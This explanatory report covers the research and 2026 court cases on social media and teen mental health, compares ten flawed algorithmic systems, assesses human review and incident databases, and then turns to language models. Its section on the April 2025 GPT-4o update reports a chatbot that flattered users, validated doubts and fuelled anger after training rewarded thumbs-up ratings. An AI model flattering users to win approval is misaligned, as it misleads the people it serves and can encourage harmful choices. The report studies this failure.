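Rates of depression among American teenagers have risen since about 2010, as smartphones and social media spread. In New Mexico, major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. The psychologists Jean Twenge, who testified in the New Mexico case, and Jonathan Haidt argue that social media is a major cause. Others, including Candice Odgers, think the evidence is far too weak to support that claim, and that depression may instead lead teenagers to use social media more.

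In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the US. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls. In 2022 they and their colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.2 between social media use and poor mental health among girls.

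If social media use and symptoms both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.06 means that 52% of girls who use social media more than average have more symptoms than average, compared with 48% of girls who use it less. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures are 56% and 44%. Neither correlation shows whether the use or the symptoms came first.

Studies that follow the same children over time can help show whether heavier social media use comes before depressive symptoms or after them. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on 11,876 American children followed from age nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher the next year, by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use. Rises in symptoms did not predict later rises in use. But a University of Manchester study of about 25,000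 pupils aged 11 to 14, published in early 2026, found no evidence that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

Compulsive use may also matter more than hours of use. In another American study from 2025, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed about 4,300 children and asked whether they felt unable to stop using social media or became upset without it. Children whose use became more compulsive were two to three times as likely to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour later. Total screen time did not predict these outcomes. These findings fit the courts' concern with addictive design, though unhappy children may be more prone to compulsive behaviour of any kind.

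Experiments on reducing use give better evidence of cause, but few involve children. In the largest, published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only a week, those who gave up Facebook felt better by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04. The Instagram effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of emotional well-being to just below the 52nd. It seemed largest among women under 25.

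In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media use and found that using it less had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed trials lasting a day with trials lasting weeks. People who give up a habit may feel worse at first, so very short trials could hide a benefit.

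Like the trials of political feeds, these experiments affect one person while everyone else carries on as before. A girl who quits a platform alone may miss her friends' plans, but she might be better off if her whole class quit. Luca Braghieri and colleagues came closer to testing this by using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. Most colleges got Facebook before it had a news feed, so the result suggests that social media can do harm without ranking, but it is weak evidence of Instagram's effect on 13-year-olds.

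In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though social media could help some teenagers and harm others. The review also lists other proposed explanations for the decline in teenage mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. Earlier that year, the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, had warned that features such as autoplay, endless scroll and notifications could encourage excessive use. The two positions are compatible because a warning requires less evidence than a finding that harm has occurred.

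### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico's case against Meta began with a jury trial over whether the company had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, in breach of a consumer protection law. On 24 March the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. Jurors did not have to find that each of these people had become ill.

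Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second part of the case, without a jury, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms a whole community. In August he ruled that it had, comparing the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, display warnings and restrict its chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

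The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial. On 25 March the jury found that negligence by both Meta and Google-owned YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies a new trial in early June, and both filed appeals in July.

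Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Meta and Snap faced another jury in late October (Euronews, *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*, 2026).

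### The settlement with 47 states

A federal trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while denying liability. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

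News reports put Meta's payment at $17 billion or $18 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the signed documents and finds that Meta must pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, an average of about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue per year. The states get the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use and the richest of them also pay.

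The table shows how the agreement treats the main features for users under 18.

| Feature | Default setting under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours in total across Facebook and Instagram |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6am |
| Notifications | Muted from 10pm to 7am and during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Like counts | Hidden |
| Endless scroll | Continues, with a notice after 15 minutes and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes |
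| Ranked feed | On, but teenagers can choose a chronological feed |
| Autoplay | On, but teenagers can turn it off |

Only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit or the night block. Messages do not count towards the limit. Neither do videos of 22 minutes or more, which gives Meta a reason to show teenagers longer videos. Most of the product changes are due by late February 2027, and an independent auditor will check them.

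Meta must also estimate users' ages instead of trusting the birthday they enter. Within a year, if it uses commercially available methods, it must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, praised these targets because they measure results rather than effort.

The time limits mainly address heavy use. In *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026), Béjar says that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be bad for a child "because of what's getting delivered". Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, was disappointed that recommendation algorithms would stay on by default. In the earlier example, the settlement would probably get Ben to bed but leave dieting videos in Ella's feed, unless she or a parent switched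 to the chronological feed. Meta did agree to keep its existing restrictions on harmful content for teenagers.

### Defective design and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore argued that the apps were badly designed products. They said a company that builds an app to keep children watching is responsible for that design, whoever made the videos, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not block the state's design claims against Meta.

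The main critics fear that this argument will weaken protection for speech. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) contends that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, "effectively gutting Section 230" without anyone repealing it. A company afraid of lawsuits might remove lawful posts, including those where teenagers describe their depression and find support. Small websites that could not afford a trial would have even more reason to do so.

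The objection is stronger for some features than for others. Meta can stop sending notifications at 2am without considering what any post says. Autoplay is harder to separate from content, because it keeps people watching only if they like the videos. A ranked feed is the hardest to separate, because ranking is a choice about which posts to show. The design argument is therefore strongest for harm from heavy use, where the science is most disputed, and weakest for harm from recommended content, which was the problem in Molly Russell's case.

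### What the courts did not have to decide

The Los Angeles jury decided what was more likely than not, as civil juries do, and only for one woman, Kaley. Her victory is weak evidence about teenagers in general, because even if the verdict is right, social media could have little effect on the average teenager. Suppose it worsens the mental health of one teenager in 100 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 300,000 participants to detect it reliably. Yet in a country with 20 million teenagers, 200,000 would be seriously worse off. Small average effects are therefore equally weak evidence against Kaley's claim.

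Judge Biedscheid did make a general finding that problematic social media use is a cause of New Mexico's youth mental health crisis. He cited the Surgeon General's warnings and a psychiatrist who was seeing many more patients addicted to digital media. This is reasonable evidence that some people cannot control their use, but it doesn't separate the effect of social media from other possible causes of rising depression. The law did not require the judge to separate them. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that a company can be liable for a public nuisance without being the only contributor to it.

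The settlement did not establish whether Meta's products caused harm, since Meta admitted no wrongdoing and had business reasons to end the trial. It could still produce useful evidence, because Florida did not join and researchers could compare its teenagers with those in Georgia and Alabama once the time limits begin. Florida's own law on children's accounts would complicate that comparison. Meta (2026) said the agreement would also set up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, using data from people who consent, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the signed documents.

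## What the cases share and where they differ

A system's complexity is a poor guide to how badly it can fail. Robodebt caused harm using a single division, while Instagram uses machine-learning models to choose posts. The table compares ten systems and gives the number of calendar years from the earliest recorded use to the first public evidence of the main fault. "Or more" means the system was already running when the researchers' data began.

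| System | Target or rule | Main fault | Who found it | Years to exposure | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending, measured by arrests | Unequal false positive rates | Journalists | 3 or more | Strong on error rates, disputed on fairness | Warnings to judges in Wisconsin |
| Impact Pro | Medical spending | Cost stood in for illness | Academics | 6 or more | Strong | New target tested, adoption unconfirmed |
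| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis, according to billing codes | Poor accuracy, late alerts | Hospital researchers | 3 | Strong | New version in 2022 |
| PredPol | Recorded crime | Learned from past policing | Academics, then journalists | 5 | Strong on unequal targeting, weak on a runaway loop | Los Angeles dropped it in 2020 |
| Dutch benefits model | Incorrect claims | Treated foreigners as a risk | Data protection authority | 7 | Strong on discrimination, weak on how much harm it added | Dropped in 2020; compensation for the wider scandal |
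| Robodebt | Yearly income averaged over fortnights | Unlawful rule, false debts | Recipients, tribunal, court | 2 (court ruling after 4) | Very strong | Refunds and two settlements |
| Facebook adverts | Bids and predicted actions | Skewed audiences for jobs and homes | Academics | Unknown | Strong for gender, weaker for race | Adjusted bids under a settlement |
| Facebook's 2018 feed | Weighted reactions | Rewarded anger | Staff, through a leak | 3 | Fairly strong on angry posts, weak on polarization | Some weights cut |
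| YouTube | Viewing time | Recommended extreme videos | Journalists and outside critics | 6 | Good that it happened, weak that it radicalised viewers | Fewer borderline recommendations |
| Instagram | Engagement | Harmful posts, compulsive use | Staff, a coroner, courts | Unknown | Strong in one child's case, disputed for teenagers in general | Court orders and a settlement |

None of the ten operators told the public about the main fault before an outsider or a leaker did.

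### Which faults would better accuracy have cured?

One way to sort the faults is to ask which would remain if each system had estimated its target perfectly. Epic's model would have been useful, provided its target was sepsis itself and not a billing code. Robodebt would have raised few false debts if it had used people's real fortnightly pay. COMPAS would have had both calibration and equal error rates, because the proofs that the two conflict do not apply to perfect prediction. But a perfect forecast of arrests would still have reproduced any unfairness in whom police arrest.

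Even with perfect predictions, the other systems would have kept their main faults. Ranking patients by predicted spending would still have placed Black patients below equally sick white patients, and forecasts of recorded crime would still have sent officers to the places where police had recorded the most crime. Facebook would still have shown lumber jobs mostly to men if men clicked on them more. A feed that predicted every comment correctly would have been even better at finding posts that led to arguments.

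Perfect prediction would not have protected Dutch parents from the all-or-nothing rule either, because a missing signature was a real error.

Several systems had more than one fault. Epic's model had a poor proxy, label leakage and too little outside testing. Robodebt used a wrong rule and was inadequately tested. The Dutch childcare model used data it had partly generated itself, and was combined with a harsh recovery rule. Fixing one fault could leave the others in place. For example, Dutch staff removed citizenship from the model, but the recovery rule stayed.

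Weak appeals processes let mistakes last longer in both the Dutch and Australian schemes, which made the other faults worse. On Facebook, people who never saw a job advert had no decision to appeal.

### Did people decide better?

A flawed algorithm may still be better than the people it replaces. The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which trained a model on past bail cases in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. It then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. Failures to appear, which the paper calls crime for short, fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear.

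Such comparisons lack some outcomes, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files, but judges see things that the files omit. Suppose two men have the same record, and one threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails him and releases the other, who returns to court. A model trained only on released people will rate both men as safe.

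Kleinberg and his co-authors reduced this problem by using differences between judges who heard similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If six of those ten were among the 18 who missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 missed it, which is two fewer than under the stricter judge.

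The lenient judge released all 90, so every outcome in that comparison is known. The method cannot show what would happen if people whom even lenient judges jail were released, so the headline figures depend partly on estimates for those people. Courthouse News reports a more limited finding by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

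*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in another large US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges did not look worse merely for being lenient. It also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

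On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. When they overrode the algorithm, nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance, and 90% did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

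Giving staff discretion worked better in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of US social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

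The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care. The workers could also consider the current allegation and whether a visit would help, and they did not follow the score mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. That estimate is less certain than the trial's main result, because the trial had no group of families for which the algorithm alone made the decisions.

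*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a similar advantage for gender fairness at Denmark's largest job portal. Across 58,765 vacancies, recruiters' own candidate lists treated men and women more equally than the algorithm's lists did. The most equal lists came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's suggestions before searching for themselves. But recruiters chose when to look, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result. The search system also hid candidates' names and gender, a protection that many employers' own recruiters may not have.

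### Human review as a safeguard

Many laws rely on human review to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some let officials override it, and some require "meaningful" review without defining it. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide any of these protections. He also argues that requiring review makes agencies too comfortable with faulty tools and shifts blame from the managers who chose a tool to the staff who use it.

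Green's criticism of the Loomis ruling on COMPAS is hard to answer. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so it has no purpose if judges may use it only to support a sentence they would have passed anyway.

Experiments show how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, so these figures do not show how often doctors would go wrong in practice.

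People can also fail to notice unfair advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow an AI system that ignored fairness as one designed to be fair. Green cites studies in which judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

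The best evidence that human review can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare staff there who sometimes saw wrong risk scores because the county's software had miscalculated some inputs. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others.

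Staff also rejected some false alarms. When the software wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they opened one in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

In the same county, the racial gap was smaller in staff decisions than in the tool's recommendations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. Staff investigated 50% of Black children and 43% of white children. These figures do not show whether staff chose the right children to investigate.

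De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could still open the original records and had learned to do the job without the tool. They also knew what the caller had said, which was not part of the tool's data. The radiologists, by contrast, had only the image that the AI product had supposedly analyzed. Review seems most likely to work when the reviewer has separate information and enough time to use it.

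Even good rules on human review are hard to enforce. Under the EU's AI Act, reviewers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. But people disagree about what makes a shortlist of job applicants fair, so a court may have no agreed answer to compare with the reviewer's. For now, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the system.

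Green would require agencies to publish evidence that a tool suits its task and that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before using the tool. The child protection trial counts against Green's general pessimism about discretion but supports this proposal. It shows that an agency can test human review before relying on it.

### Why known failures give no failure rate

Investigators had some form of access to every system in the table, such as open records, a leak or adverts that anyone could buy. Without such access, the public learns little about a system, as with Amazon's recruiting tool.

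The ten known failures don't show how often such systems fail, because they could come from 20 systems or from 20,000. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to test a random sample of the systems in use, and nobody has a complete list of them. The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

Incident databases collect many more cases but don't solve this problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm).

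The two totals differ partly because of how the databases work. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories and may count one failure several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

Before a failure enters either database, someone must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it qualifies. If half of the failures that reached each of these six steps passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

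Some failures are much more likely to become public than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may be in the news within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, where no victim can afford to sue and no journalist reports it.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency rarely produces a single event to report. None of its records contains a child's own account. The incident databases are skewed towards large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent,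 but that may partly reflect how many people use OpenAI's products and how closely journalists watch the company.

Rising totals are also hard to interpret, because they don't account for how much systems are used. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, and the total had grown by about half when Mengesha and colleagues counted again in 2026. But if a system's failures double while its use triples, its failure rate falls by a third. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately, and draw no conclusion when they have too little data.

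The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators examine each serious accident and publish what went wrong. The database relies mainly on news reports, which rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. Its editors began recording official responses in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents.

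## Which lessons carry over to systems built on language models

Each earlier system did one job and produced one kind of output, such as a score, a debt notice or a ranked feed. A single language model can screen job applicants, advise a teenager and write software. It answers in free text, and developers increasingly let it take actions by itself. Despite these differences, which make testing harder, several of the old faults have already reappeared in language models.

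### A chatbot trained to please

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the researchers' term for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

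OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, software rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

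Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The table uses invented ratings to show how different weights can change which answer training favours.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Facebook's engagement weights had the same weakness, since they rewarded a reaction whether or not it was good for anyone. But Facebook's formula only selected from posts people had written, while OpenAI's changed what the chatbot wrote.

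OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But this trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

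After GPT‑4o's sycophancy problem, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if the metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better target than an instant rating, though flattery may also keep people satisfied for years.

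The fault lasted days, whereas Facebook's 2018 weights stayed secret for three years. Users could see the flattery in their own chats, and it was extreme enough to recognise, but milder flattery is harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did.

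One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random verdicts would also have cleared about half. The comparison with human advice on general questions is more convincing.

Cheng and her co-authors then ran two randomised experiments on the effects of flattery. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary dispute and an AI's advice on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

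Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train on user ratings therefore risk making their chatbots more flattering. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so the effects of months of use remain uncertain.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering replies in under 6% of the company's sycophancy tests, down from 14.5%. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

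### Chatbots and minors

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

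In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death that April. He had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He died about two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so it cannot have contributed, but his parents blame the earlier version.

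Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, so the complaints did not come from eight independent investigations. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

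Chatbot lawsuits face different legal obstacles from the social media cases. Section 230 covers users' posts, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, so lawyers can sue over the replies themselves instead of relying on design claims, as Kaley's lawyers did. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

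Proving cause is no easier with chatbots, since teenagers may turn to them because they are already distressed. A full record of the conversation helps, as Molly Russell's social media accounts helped the coroner, but families may not have one. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports on a North Carolina couple who say that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, endangered their 13-year-old daughter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which also summarises this case, the complaint relies on the school's logs of what she typed, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them.

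### CVs that differ only in the name

Researchers test language models for hiring bias by giving them CVs that are identical except for the name and comparing the outputs. Joe Collier used the same method at St George's on a much smaller scale. The tests on language models have produced conflicting results.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington published one of the first large audits, which tested models that measure how closely a CV matches a job description. Jiafu An and colleagues, and separately David Rozado, tested chatbots in 2025. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates.

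| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three models, over 500 CVs, nine occupations | White names favoured in 85% of tests, women's names in 11% |
| An and colleagues | Five models, about 361,000 CVs with random names and qualifications | Women scored higher and Black men lower, changing the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points |
| Rozado | 22 models choosing between a man and a woman for 70 professions | Woman chosen 57% of the time |
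| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models with realistic instructions | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |

The findings conflict partly because they measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is the share of statistical tests in which white names had a significant advantage, even a small one, not the share of jobs that white applicants won. The models also differ. Developers train chatbots to avoid prejudice, which may make them overcorrect, while the matching models in the first audit mainly learned which texts resemble each other. Nobody has shown that these differences fully explain the conflict.

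A model's bias can also depend on its prompt. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with simple prompts, but bias appeared when they added the realistic details, and telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove it. Altering the models' internal calculations worked better, cutting the gap to below 2.5 points. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its model passed a fairness test even though an employer using different prompts would get biased results. Amsterdam's welfare model also passed its tests after reweighting, but in the pilot it was biased in the opposite direction.

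Rozado found that language models comparing two job candidates chose the one listed first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than that of gender. A test for racial or gender bias would miss this fault. Employers can reduce it by running each comparison in both orders.

Real CVs contain many clues besides the name, such as the women's colleges that Amazon's tool marked down, so deleting names would not remove the problem. Employers also cannot count on recruiters to correct biased suggestions. In a 2025 experiment with 528 people by Wilson, Caliskan and others, participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

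### Mobley v. Workday

These audits use invented applicants. The main court case about real applicants concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and receiving no offers. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections came within hours, and that his CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

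Mobley v. Workday covers job applications since September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it is not only about newer language models. One of the disputed tools extracts skills from a job advert and a CV and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and reproduce their biases, which Workday denies.

Workday argues that employers make the decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. She reasoned that Workday could be liable if its software played a part in deciding who got an interview. In May 2025, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed other applicants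 over 40 to join the age claim. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at that stage, so the order is not a finding that the software discriminates.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, and a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday replied that its tools look "only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Such tools could still be biased, as Impact Pro was even though it ignored race, and as Amazon's tool was even though it read only CVs.

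More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to reject those classes and break up the group bringing the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

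That comparison is weak evidence for Workday, because almost all applications are rejected. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million offers through the platform in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Even a serious bias would be hard to see in a list of rejections. The same figures also weaken Mobley's personal story. Workday handles applications from millions of people, and if every application had a one-in-13 chance, about one in 3,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers by luck alone.

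To settle whether Workday's scores are biased by age, someone must compare them across age groups among similarly qualified applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not done this because the data they obtained do not include age. ProPublica had each defendant's race when it tested COMPAS. The next hearing in the Workday case is on 9 March 2027.

### Models trained on other models' text

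Language models learn from text on the internet, which now includes a lot of text written by other models. This could create a feedback loop in which rare words and unusual facts disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human writing, and a new model learns only from 1,000 words written by an older model that uses the word with the same probability. The chance that the word never appears in those 1,000 words is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the new model can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the output of the one before it.

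Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train a second model, and repeated the cycle. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, quality declined only slightly.

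Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that discarding the old data is unrealistic, because new text is added to the internet without replacing everything already there. They studied a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which the first round produces an average error E. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n × E. If the data accumulate, the error is at most:

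E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

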